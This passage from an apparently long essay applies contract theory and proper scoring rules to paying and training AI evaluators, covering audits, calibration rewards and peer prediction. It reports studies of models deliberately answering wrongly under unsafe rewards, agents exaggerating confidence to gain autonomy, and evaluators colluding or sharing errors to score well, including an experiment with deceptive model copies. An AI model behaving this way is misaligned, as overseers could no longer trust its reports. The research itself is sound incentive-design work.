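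The best contract then gives unequal shares to identical experts. The shares are proportional to the terms of the harmonic series, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For three experts, these terms add up to 11/6. Adding 1 for the principal gives 17/6, so the experts get 6/17, 3/17 and 2/17 of the result. The principal's worst-case regret is 11/17 of v, or about 19.4 when v is 30.

| Three experts, v = 30 | Regret with equal shares of 1/4 | Regret with 6/17, 3/17 and 2/17 |
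|---|---|---|
| All information is free | 22.5 | 19.4 |
| One finding needed, just too costly | 22.5 | 19.4 |
| Two findings needed, just too costly | 15 | 19.4 |
| Three findings needed, just too costly | 7.5 | 19.4 |

"Just too costly" means that the cost slightly exceeds the share of one of the experts needed. If one finding is enough, only the expert with the largest share, 10.6, has to be willing to work. If its cost is just above 10.6, it won't work, and the principal loses the entire first-best of 19.4. If two findings are needed, the second expert must also be willing to work for its share of 5.3. Two costs of 5.3 add up to 10.6, so the loss is again 19.4, and three costs of 3.5 give the same total.

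Equal shares protect too much against cases where several findings are needed. When three experts must each pay just over 7.5 to do the work, the total cost is so high that little is lost if nobody does it. The principal does better by giving one expert a larger share and the others smaller ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer relate this to Winter's 2004 result that the best rewards for a team may have to differ between identical members.

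If costs can differ by up to a factor of two, the best shares for three experts are 6/19, 4/19 and 3/19, and the worst-case regret rises to 13/19 of v, or 20.5. As the possible differences grow without limit, the shares return to a quarter each. Unequal shares help more in larger groups. With ten experts and equal costs, they reduce the worst-case regret from 91% of v to about 75%. That is still most of the value, and Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal with several experts look for other mechanisms, such as asking them to report one another's costs.

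### When the first-best is within reach

The result of Whitmeyer and Zhang that large enough penalties secure the first-best depends on far more knowledge. Their principal knows how much every possible investigation costs the expert, and the truth eventually comes out. She can then get almost any information she wants at its bare cost. (The exception is information that would make him certain.)

The ±5 contract does this for a critic with a single test. A critic that can choose how thoroughly to test needs stronger incentives. Suppose a test that is right with probability q costs 33.3 × (q − ½)². The 80% test still costs 3, but a 65% test costs only 0.75. With a bonus of 10 for a right call, the critic earns more from the 65% test, which nets 5.75, than from the 80% test, which nets 5. A right call has to pay 20 more than a wrong one to make the 80% test the critic's best choice.

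The principal can pay 7 for a right call and charge 13 for a wrong one. The critic then earns 3 on average, and the rent is zero. If pay can't be negative, she has to pay 20 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one, which averages 16 and gives a rent of 13. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that this pattern holds in general. The information the principal wants determines the differences between the payments in each state, so she can choose only the level of pay in each state. When the expert has no better alternative elsewhere, limited liability forces her to raise that level until the lowest payment in each state is zero.

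Overpayment shrinks or disappears when the expert has good alternatives. If the critic could earn 13 per program elsewhere, she would have to pay it 16 even if she could watch it work, 3 for the test and 13 for the income it gives up. The contract that pays 20 or 0 also pays 16 on average, so limited liability adds nothing to her costs. If the critic could earn only 5 elsewhere, she could get tests of up to about 63% accuracy for what she would pay if she could watch it work, but more accurate tests would cost her extra. This is what Whitmeyer and Zhang mean by their condition that she must not ask the expert to learn too much, given his alternatives and the cost of learning.

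Selling the program to the critic is less reliable if the critic can run the test and then walk away before paying the price of 27. If the program passes, the critic buys it and expects 60 − 27 = 33. If the program fails, the critic leaves. The critic's average gain is 16.5, or 13.5 after subtracting the cost of the test, and the principal collects 27 only half the time. The contract that pays 7 or −13 avoids this problem because the critic expects 3 after either test outcome and so has no reason to leave.

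Hiring a risk-averse expert costs more than the first-best, but some of the extra money compensates him for uncertain pay and isn't rent. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that he gets no rent if he can bear losses but can't leave after learning. If he can leave, he usually gets rent on top of that compensation.

### Contracts for a principal who knows almost everything

A pure share can be the wrong contract when the principal knows something about the agent's costs but not their exact values. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) studies an agent who produces output. The principal knows the agent's possible actions and the odds of each outcome, but only a range for the costs. The paper measures her regret against the best contract she could have offered had she known the costs, an easier standard than the first-best.

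Linear contracts don't give the best possible guarantee here, because a principal who knows the odds can often write a contract much cheaper than any share. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that the gap between linear and optimal contracts can grow in proportion to the number of actions. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, because their principal lacks the information needed to write anything better. Linear contracts also give the best guarantee when the principal knows each action's cost and average result but not the odds, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026).

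The solution of Bernasconi and colleagues still uses a share, but only as a supplement. The principal starts with the best contract for one cost in the range and adds a small fraction of whatever she has left after paying it. The bonus of 10 shows why that helps. If the test costs 3.1 instead of 3, the critic stops testing, and the principal goes from keeping 22 to losing 5. Suppose she adds 2% of what remains after the bonus. The critic's incentive rises from 3 to 3.54, and she gives up only 0.44 on average. (The critic then owes 2 whenever a flawed program ships. In the paper's model output is never negative, so this doesn't happen.)

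The bound on the principal's regret is proportional to the square root of her uncertainty about costs, so reducing that uncertainty to a hundredth reduces the bound to a tenth. No contract can improve on this square-root rate in the worst case, even if she randomises or offers a menu of contracts.

### Learning the price over time

A principal who hires the same critic many times can try different contracts. In *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) design an algorithm for a principal who initially doesn't know the agent's costs or what the agent can learn. The algorithm estimates the potential profit from the best scoring rule for each level of effort, erring on the high side where it has little data. It then offers the rule for the most promising level, adjusted slightly to ensure that the agent prefers that level.

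Total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the bound on average regret per round falls roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). Halving that bound takes about eight times as many rounds. Regret is measured against the best scoring rule the principal could have offered with full knowledge. Payments under that rule still can't be negative, so learning doesn't remove the rent that comes from limited liability. In the running example, she could learn to pay 8 instead of 15 but would never get down to 3.

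The algorithm also requires that the truth come out after every round and that the principal see which action the agent took, though she need not see its cost or what it revealed. Observing the action removes much of the moral hazard, and this requirement suits only some kinds of work. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025), a follow-up, gives the example of an online survey that the principal can require the agent to host on her company's website.

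Finally, the agent has to care only about the current round. A principal who doesn't know the cost of the test might start with a bonus of 20 and lower it until the critic's accuracy drops. A critic that looks ahead could idle as soon as the bonus reached 15, as if the test were more expensive than it is. It would lose 1.5 per program while the low bonus lasted. If the principal responded by restoring the bonus to 20, the critic would then net 13 per program, instead of the 5 it would get once she had found the right bonus.

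## What payment means for an AI evaluator

The rents in the last section are money that the principal pays and does not get back. A company that buys code reviews from an AI provider faces this loss, but a developer that trains its own reviewer does not, because the model in training receives a *reward*, which is a number used to steer the training. A reward of 1,000 costs the developer no more than a reward of 1.

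In one common training method, the model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The developer is the principal, and the scoring program serves as the contract.

Economists proved their theorems for payments in money. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from how training works, not a published result. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write.)

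| Assumption | Provider paid in money | Model trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can refuse the contract | Yes, a provider won't knowingly sell at a loss | No |
| Pay can't fall below zero | Usually; a provider might refund a fee but rarely covers a client's losses | No, a reward can be any number |
| Effort costs the evaluator something | Yes, computing time | Only if the developer deducts something for it, such as a penalty for long answers |
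| Effort is hidden | Yes, the client sees the text but not the model that wrote it | Partly; the developer can count tokens but can't easily tell which of them mattered |
| Only average pay matters | Roughly, for a firm with many small contracts | Roughly, because the updates follow average reward |
| The evaluator finds its best response | Roughly | Not reliably, because training reinforces only what the model happens to try |
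| The truth comes out | Depends on the task | Often, because the developer can train on old cases with known answers |
| The evaluator has no stake in the decision | Not if the provider also sells the work under review | Not if another part of the reward depends on the decision |

### Buying work from a provider

Most providers charge by the token. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) pointed out in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* that this gives a provider a reason to answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one it promised. The client may attribute a weak answer to chance. A review service that switches to a cheaper model is in effect skipping the test.

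One remedy is to pay the provider according to an automatic quality score. The client knows from past data how often each of the provider's models earns each score. She doesn't know what the models cost to run, only that the best one costs at most b more than the cheapest. Payments can't be negative.

They prove that designing the cheapest such contract is the same problem as designing a statistical test of whether the best model did the work. Let TP be the probability that the client pays when the best model did the work, and FP the highest probability that she pays when another model did it. The cheapest contract uses the test with the lowest ratio of FP to TP, and its average cost is

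b / (1 − FP/TP).

In the running example, a bonus for a correct call pays out 80% of the time after a test and 50% of the time after a guess. With b = 3, the formula gives an average payment of 3 / (1 − 5/8) = 8, the same as before. A companion formula gives the smallest possible maximum payment as b divided by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which here is 3 / (1 − 0.5 − 0.2) = 10, the size of the bonus.

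Saig and colleagues tested their contracts on benchmark results for the Llama 2 and Code Llama models, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The contract had to make the largest version the provider's best choice. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the provider's exact costs raised the necessary payment by just under 15%. The easier set needed the more expensive contract because the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower and a passing answer was weaker evidence of which model had written it.

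On a set of conversations that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, the lowest average payment rose by 15%, from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens. The lowest possible maximum payment rose by 7.6%, from $6.16 to $6.63, though the paper gives this increase as 1.7%. The contract with that lowest maximum paid nothing for the worst grade, a basic rate for the middle grades and a premium for the best.

These models are long out of date, but the formulas need only the score frequencies and a bound on costs. The harder problem for a client buying reviews is finding a score that shows whether a review was right.

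### Inspecting only after a first look

Scoring quality well can itself be expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) lets the client start with a cheap, coarse signal and then decide whether to pay for a closer inspection. Her contract states in advance which signals will lead to an inspection and what she will pay in each case.

In their first experiment, the client wanted answers from GPT-4o, but the provider could substitute GPT-4o Mini or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The data came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 prompts. The coarse signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The cheaper GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so a short answer was a mildly good sign. Under the best contract, the client inspected only short answers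 and paid $0.47 for those that won the comparison. She paid $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. Assuming a winning answer was worth $2 to her, she kept $1.00 on average, 14% more than under the best contract without this flexibility.

The second experiment used 500 real bug reports from SWE-Bench and six OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The first signal came from running two tests, and an inspection consisted of eight more. When tests were cheap, the client's best policy was to inspect if both initial tests had passed. As the price rose, the best policy became to inspect only if both had failed, and eventually not to inspect at all.

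In the running example, suppose users reveal the truth about every program the principal ships, and auditing a held program costs her d. Without audits, her cheapest contract pays the critic 13 on average. If she audits every held program, using the critic's own verdict as the coarse signal, the bonus of 10 for a correct call works again and the critic averages 8. This saves her 5 on average. She holds half of the programs, so the audits cost d/2 on average and are worthwhile if d is below 10.

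Random audits look even better. The principal could audit one held program in a hundred, pay 1,000 if it proves flawed, and pay nothing for the holds she doesn't audit. The critic's incentives stay the same, but the principal now spends only 0.005d per program on audits. She could save more by auditing one in a thousand and paying 10,000. Saig's team proves that she can always save more this way, so there is no best contract, and near-optimal contracts involve huge payments that almost never occur.

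Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that each restore a best contract. Under the first, the principal can't commit to a probability of auditing. Under the second, an audit can only lower the payment. Suppose the second applies, and the principal audits a share π of held programs and pays 10 for each hold unless an audit shows it was a mistake. The critic's average pay is then 13 − 5π, and the audits cost 0.5πd. The saving in pay and the cost of audits are both proportional to π, so she should audit all held programs if d is below 10 and none if it is above. They also find that random auditing still saves money in some other cases under either restriction.

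The cost of inspection can also use up the entire gain from the work. In their example, work that costs the provider 1 is worth 2 to the client, but the first signal reveals nothing and an inspection costs 1. The client has to inspect and then pay the provider at least 1, so she is left with nothing, although the first-best surplus is 1.

### A reward that costs nothing

In training, most of the reason to keep payments low disappears. When each answer's reward is compared with the average of its group, adding the same number to every reward in the group changes nothing, so paying 10 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one has the same effect as paying 5 and −5. For the same reason, the added terms that made linear shares so expensive under limited liability have no effect. The contracts in the last section that got the test run did so for average payments between 3 and 28, but those averages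 don't rank them as training rewards.

The size of the bonus still matters when the reward has several parts. Suppose the developer deducts 0.001 for every token and the test takes 300 tokens, so running it incurs a penalty of 0.3. With a bonus of R for a right call, testing raises the average bonus by 0.3R, so R has to exceed 1 to outweigh the penalty. Under the quadratic rule, testing adds only 0.09R, so R has to exceed about 3.3. A larger R would be expensive if it were paid in money, but a developer can set an AI's reward to R = 100 under either rule.

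A very large R can train the critic to waste computing. With R = 100, a critic that uses 300 more tokens to be right one percentage point more often earns a bonus of 1 and incurs a penalty of only 0.3, so the reward favors the extra work. That percentage point is worth 1 to the principal. If the 300 tokens actually cost 3, the developer loses money on computing, even though she pays no rent.

The developer can avoid this because she pays for the computing herself and knows its price. If the reward is the full result of the decision minus the real cost of the computing, the test earns 30 − 3 = 27 and the free skim that is right 55% of the time earns 5. An investigation that can't change the decision earns a negative reward. This is the old solution of selling the project to the agent, except that this agent doesn't need money and can't go bankrupt. The developer gives nothing away by basing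 the reward on the full result, so she has no reason to use a half share.

The results about which behaviour a payment rule favours carry over to AI evaluators. If two investigations take the same effort, multiplying the reward doesn't change which earns more. When nine programs in ten are sound, a reward for correct calls, however large, gives the critic no reason to run the 80% test. A rule with a bend in it still rewards some news that is irrelevant to the decision. The argument for linear shares is therefore stronger for a developer who can measure the results of decisions than for a client, because the main objection to the shares was their expense.

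A provider under contract can respond to a bonus for something it has never done, but training can't reinforce testing if none of the model's sampled answers includes the test. The result of a decision is also a noisy training signal, because one flawed program in five passes the test. A score for the critic's stated probability can distinguish between answers that lead to the same decision, which may speed up learning even if the score rewards slightly different behavior.

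### Being right and knowing it

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is another bonus for a correct call, and it gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will produce overconfident models. It also describes an open-source project's alternative for models that pick one option from a list. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the probability the model gave the option it picked. On average, the resulting updates follow half the gradient of the Brier score, so they improve the model's probabilities as well as its choices. The method suits cases where only the chosen option's outcome becomes known.

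Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write out an answer and a confidence q. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

With the Brier term alone, a model can score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer with an honest q = 0.6 scores −0.24 on average, while giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting q = 0 scores 0. With the correctness term included, an honest report of a probability p scores p² on average. The 60% answer then scores 0.36 and the deliberate error still scores 0, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and state its real confidence.

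They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model's *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, was 0.03 after training with this reward and 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with correctness alone. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training with this reward. The reward also helped on unfamiliar questions, but the model's confidence there was still often wrong.

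*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards of this kind are safe. The average reward for an honest report must never fall as the chance of being right rises, or the model gains by answering some questions wrongly on purpose. If the Brier term has weight k, an honest report earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of being right, and this meets the condition only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, a deliberate error earns more on average than an honest report on any answer that is less than 50% likely to be right. Using an unweighted logarithmic score instead of the Brier term raises that threshold to about 65%. Damani's team tried some unsafe rewards and found no clear cases of deliberate error, but Tan and colleagues report that it occurs on practical datasets, for selected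 questions.

This is the same problem as the critic that recommended holding every program because a held program is easy to predict. Here the answer is the recommended action, the confidence is the forecast, and nobody scores the answers the model didn't give. The safety condition also matches the one Oesterheld and Conitzer derived for decision scoring rules: expected pay must be convex and never fall as the expected result rises. Since y is always 0 or 1, the reward Damani and colleagues used equals 2(qy − ½q²). Apart from its scale, this is the smooth price list for shares from the section on decision scoring rules, without the free shares.

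It therefore rewards useless information, as the price list does. Suppose a model's answer has a 50% chance of being right. The model could use its remaining tokens to check the answer conclusively, although it has no other answer to offer, or to apply a better method that raises the chance to 60%. The check raises its average reward by 0.25 and the better method by only 0.11. A reward for correctness alone would add 0 for the check and 0.1 for the better method. The check is useful if somebody will discard low-confidence answers, but otherwise the reward favours the wrong activity.

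Later methods build on the same combination. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

### Five proper rules, five forecasters

In theory, every strictly proper rule leads to the same honest forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes the rules interchangeable as training rewards. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule between runs. The model saw articles from before a cutoff date, and its reward depended on what happened afterwards.

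Three of the rules were the logarithmic, quadratic (Brier) and spherical scores. The other two came from the beta family, which lets a designer choose where the curve of expected pay bends most. The curve bends most at low probabilities under Beta(2,8) and near one half under Beta(8,8). The table gives the results on 965 new questions, with five forecasts for each. Lower is better for the Brier score and the calibration error.

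| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, but the model trained with Beta(8,8) did worst. This fits the theory that a rule's curve must bend at any probability a forecaster might come to believe. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts were low, and Beta(8,8) gives almost no extra reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% one. The model also wrote more than seven times as much per forecast as the one trained with the spherical rule. No reward depended on length, so none penalized the extra writing, which didn't bring better forecasts.

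The smaller differences are less certain, because each row describes a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the logarithmic rule and three with the quadratic rule, the logarithmic models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. A difference in the kind of error persisted. The team estimated that the quadratic models' forecasts contained more relevant information, while the logarithmic models' forecasts had less bias and less random noise. Averaging many forecasts can remove much of the noise, so a user who does this might prefer the quadratic rule, whereas someone who acts on a single forecast might not.

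A rule's propriety doesn't determine how close 200 training steps, with eight sampled forecasts per question, bring a model to the report with the highest expected score. The team also used the same training settings for every rule, so some rules might have done better with different settings. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of question, so it can't establish which rule is best, but it does show that developers should test their choice of rule.

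### When confidence buys autonomy

People who supervise AI agents often let the agent act alone if it is confident enough and ask for permission otherwise. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, argue that this arrangement conflicts with honest reporting. In their model, an agent with a real chance p of success reports r and receives

w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R.

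S is its average score under a proper rule, q(r) is the probability that the principal approves, and R is the reward for the task. The weights w_C and w_A set the importance of calibration and autonomy.

Suppose a coding agent wants to ship a program that has passed the 80% test, and the principal approves reports of 0.9 or more. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 lowers the agent's expected score by 0.1² = 0.01. If w_C and R are both 1, any autonomy weight above 0.01 makes the exaggeration worthwhile. A program that has failed the test has a true probability of 0.2, so reporting 0.9 would lower the expected score by 0.7² = 0.49.

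The principal can allow for this by requiring a higher report. If she wants to approve programs that are at least 70% likely to be sound, and the autonomy weight is 0.04, she should require a report of 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. Agents with a true probability between 0.7 and 0.9 will all report 0.9, so she approves the right programs but no longer gets honest reports. If the autonomy weight exceeds 0.09, she will approve some programs that are less than 70% likely to be sound even if she requires a report of 1.

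Lovén and colleagues conclude that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report honestly and act without permission at the same time. It can do two of the three by asking permission when it is unsure, exaggerating, or switching to an easier task that it is confident about.

The result depends on several assumptions. The agent knows its own chance of success and the principal doesn't. The principal announces her approval rule first. Some of the most useful actions fall short of her threshold, and every report gets a score whether or not she approves the action. The agent can't refuse to take part, an assumption that fits a trained model better than a hired firm. The agent must also report honestly in each case. An agent that always reported its average success rate would look perfectly calibrated in the usual statistics, but its reports would be useless for deciding which actions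 to approve.

The most questionable assumption is that the agent has a stake in approval. The agent's position is like that of Boutilier's weather forecaster, and Boutilier's remedy of cancelling the stake should work if the developer controls the whole reward. The developer could leave out any bonus for autonomy, or give the agent the same credit whether the principal approves or refuses. Cancelling the stake is harder if the agent earns its reward by completing tasks, because the developer would have to estimate what each refused task would have earned.

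The paper's evidence that real training would produce the exaggeration is mostly theoretical. If a model's reports scatter evenly around the truth, those that land above the threshold win approval and earn more, so training pulls the average report upward. The team also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, repeated it on two more families of open models, and found the predicted effects each time. However, the experiment sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, so it shows how selection affects reported confidence but doesn't test what happens when training changes the model.

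One proposed solution is to pass tasks that fall below the threshold to a trusted person or a stronger model, which requires some way of enforcing honest reports. The other is to have a separate critic make the report instead of the agent, and to reward the critic only for calibration. The critic then has no reason to exaggerate, but it must know as much about the agent's chances as the agent does. If its estimates are slightly off, its calibration score worsens only with the square of the error, but the number of unsuitable actions that get approved grows in proportion to the error, so a critic with an excellent score can still lead to many such approvals.

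## Paying reviewers when the truth is rarely revealed

A scoring rule compares a verdict with the truth, and a linear share depends on the result of a decision. For much of reviewers' work, the principal observes neither the truth nor the result. Nobody ever settles whether most scientific papers deserved publication, and a flaw in a program can stay hidden for years after release. The principal's three main substitutes are to check a few verdicts against a judgment she trusts, to wait for a result she can measure later, and to compare the reviewers' reports with one another.

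### Spot checks

Suppose users no longer bring flaws to light, and the principal has a trusted engineer audit a random fraction π of the programs after the critic has given its verdict. The critic earns R if an audit confirms the verdict and nothing otherwise, so it earns nothing on a program that nobody audits. Guessing then earns 0.5πR on average, and running the 80% test earns 0.8πR. The incentive to test is 0.3πR, and to cover the cost of 3 the bonus must be

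R = 10/π.

If the principal audits one program in ten, R is 100. The average payment stays at 8 because the critic collects the larger bonus proportionately less often. If the critic is risk-neutral, auditing less often therefore raises the largest payment but not the average payment.

This holds only if the principal pays nothing for unaudited work. Suppose she pays W for every program unless an audit shows that the verdict was wrong. The incentive is again 0.3πW, so W still has to be 100 when she audits one program in ten. But the critic also collects W on all the unaudited programs, and its average pay is 98.

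Li and colleagues put the same relation the other way round: with a fixed maximum score, the incentive falls in proportion to the probability of a check. A principal who can't pay more than 100 for a single verdict has to audit at least a tenth of the programs. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, use a general formula for yes-or-no questions at even odds. If the work costs c and settles the question with probability p, the smallest sufficient maximum is 2c/p. With spot checks it becomes 2c/(πp). (The 80% test corresponds to p = 0.6, since a critic that learned the answer 60% of the time and guessed otherwise would also be right 80% of the time.)

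Risk aversion is a much bigger obstacle when audits are rare. When every program was audited, no bonus was large enough once the critic's risk-aversion coefficient θ reached about 0.31. If the principal audits one program in ten, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.011. A critic with that θ is not extremely risk-averse; it would trade a 50% chance of 100 for a certain 37.

The trusted judgment can also be wrong, and an error rate of 25% doubles the required bonus, as it did with the survey of trial users. With audits of one program in ten, the bonus must then be 200. The critic must also be unable to predict which programs the engineer will audit. If the engineer audits only short programs because they are quicker to read, the critic will test only those.

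A developer who trains a critic can leave the unaudited programs out of the training data, so she doesn't have to raise the reward as audits become rarer. But if the programs she can audit differ from the ones she can't, the critic may learn habits that work only on the auditable ones.

### Waiting for a result

Sometimes the truth comes out slowly, and the principal can pay the critic a share of the result as it stands at some later date. The danger is that hidden flaws look like successes in the meantime. Suppose a flawed program brings in the same 100 as a sound one until somebody finds the flaw, and that this happens within a year only 40% of the time. On the principal's books at the end of the year, a flawed program that she shipped averages

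0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 100 = +20.

A critic paid a share of the measured result earns most by recommending every program without testing it. Shipping everything gives an average measured result of 60, while shipping only the programs that pass the test gives 42. The test raises the measured result only if more than 62.5% of flaws are discovered in time. If 80% are, the test adds 14 instead of 30, and the critic's share has to rise from 10% to about 21% to make testing worthwhile for the critic.

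If the principal knows the discovery rate, she can correct for it. If the rate is 40%, for example, she can count each discovered flaw as a loss of 400, so that the average for a flawed program is again −100. The critic must then bear its share of the 400. Without an estimate of the discovery rate, she can't tell whether the share she pays the critic rewards careful testing or reckless approval.

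Judgments such as paper reviews raise a further difficulty, because a journal has no obvious result to pay reviewers a share of. It could count later citations, but publication itself attracts citations, and a rejected paper may never appear anywhere.

### Comparing reviewers with one another

*Peer prediction* needs no outside truth, because it scores a report by how well it predicts what other evaluators report. In the crudest version, two critics test the same program independently, and each earns a bonus R if their verdicts agree. If both run the 80% test, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A critic that guesses agrees half the time. Testing therefore raises a critic's expected bonus by 0.18R, so R has to be about 16.7.

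| The principal compares the verdict with | Bonus | Average pay per critic |
|---|---|---|
| An audit of every program | 10 | 8 |
| An audit of one program in ten | 100 | 8 |
| A survey of trial users that is right 75% of the time | 20 | 13 |
| The verdict of a second critic that runs the 80% test | 16.7 | 11.3 |

Like the survey, the second critic is a noisy substitute for the audit, and the principal has to pay both critics. But the last row assumes that both critics check the programs. If both call every program sound without checking, they always agree, and each collects the full 16.7.

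Adding a few audits doesn't easily break up this arrangement. Suppose the principal audits one program in ten, pays for a correct verdict on those, and pays the agreement bonus on the rest. A critic whose partner calls everything sound loses half of its agreement bonuses by testing honestly. To make up for that, the principal has to pay 350 for a verdict that an audit confirms, compared with 100 under spot checks alone, so the agreement bonus makes the audits less effective.

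Better mechanisms reward a report only for what it adds. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt one to language models from earlier work by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu. (This is Micah Carroll, not the Gabriel Carroll of the theorems on linear shares.) It works as follows:

1. Several evaluators answer the same question without seeing one another's answers.
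2. The principal picks one answer as the *source*, which she will score, and another as the *target*.
3. A separate model, here called the predictor, states how probable it finds the target answer.
4. The predictor then reads the source answer and states the probability again.
5. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
6. The principal repeats this for every pair of answers and every predictor, and averages the scores.

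The principal can pay the predictor too, by the logarithmic scoring rule.

In the running example, the predictor initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the target's verdict being "sound". It raises this to 0.68 after reading an honest source verdict of "sound". The source then scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the target said "sound" and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it said "flawed". An honest critic that ran the test averages 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.07. A critic that reports the opposite of what it found averages −0.21, and one that guesses averages −0.07.

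If everyone calls every program sound, the predictor is certain of the target's answer before it reads the source, so every score is zero. Skipping the test no longer earns a bonus, but it is still an equilibrium. A critic that tests while the others don't would spend 3 on the test and earn nothing, because it can't improve a prediction that is already perfect.

### Shared errors

The running example also shows a worse weakness in the logarithmic score. Suppose the first critic runs the 80% test, and the principal scores the second critic by how well its verdict predicts the first one's. The predictor has access to the rate at which the two critics agree.

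| The second critic runs | Its verdict is right | The critics agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80% test with its own independent errors | 80% | 68% | 0.07 |
| A test that never errs | 100% | 80% | 0.19 |
| The first critic's test, with the same errors | 80% | 100% | 0.69 |

The second critic earns less than a third as much by running a flawless test as by repeating the first one's mistakes. Two copies of the same language model, or two models that learned from much the same text, may well share errors without colluding. Critics who both skip testing and call a program sound whenever it has an even number of lines also agree every time and score 0.69, although their verdicts are worthless.

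This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' incentive theorem. In their model, each evaluator has one private answer, which it can report honestly or change by some rule, and all evaluators and predictors share a prior over combinations of answers. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. But the model gives evaluators nothing else to coordinate on, such as the number of lines, and it leaves out the effort that evaluation takes. In a second theorem, which drops the shared prior, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the evaluators and predictors are numerous and their priors come from the same population. Neither theorem covers collusion.

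### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, using models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. They used the correct answers only to check the results. For comparison, they had a single model grade each answer directly, a common setup called a *model judge*.

In the training experiment, the researchers first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To restore it, they had four copies of the model answer each question, one of them told to deceive, and used SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of the size, as the predictor. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Rewards from a model judge worked less well, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion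 parameters.

They also measured how well each method's scores separated honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the evaluators were over 100 times larger than the predictor. The team's explanation is that a weak predictor must rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one harms it a lot, whereas a strong predictor can work out the answer itself and learns little from the source.

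However, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of models, and the highest figure came from a predictor larger than the evaluators. The results also change when the aim is to identify correct answers. This table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness.

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
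|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no quantity tend to be low even for a good score. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, correct answers scored lower on average than wrong ones, while a judge of the same size gave the best results of all. So peer prediction looks useful when the only available judge is weak, and a capable judge does better without it. Its usefulness also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

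The scores' effect also depended on how many evaluators were deceptive. With four evaluators and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the scores penalised a lone deceiver but favoured deception when two or more were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the scores still favoured honesty when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three.

Qiu and colleagues advise users to try several predictors on a small set of tasks with known answers and keep the one that works best. In effect, the principal still needs spot checks, but she uses them to choose the mechanism rather than to set each reviewer's pay.

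### Asking whether two reports share a source

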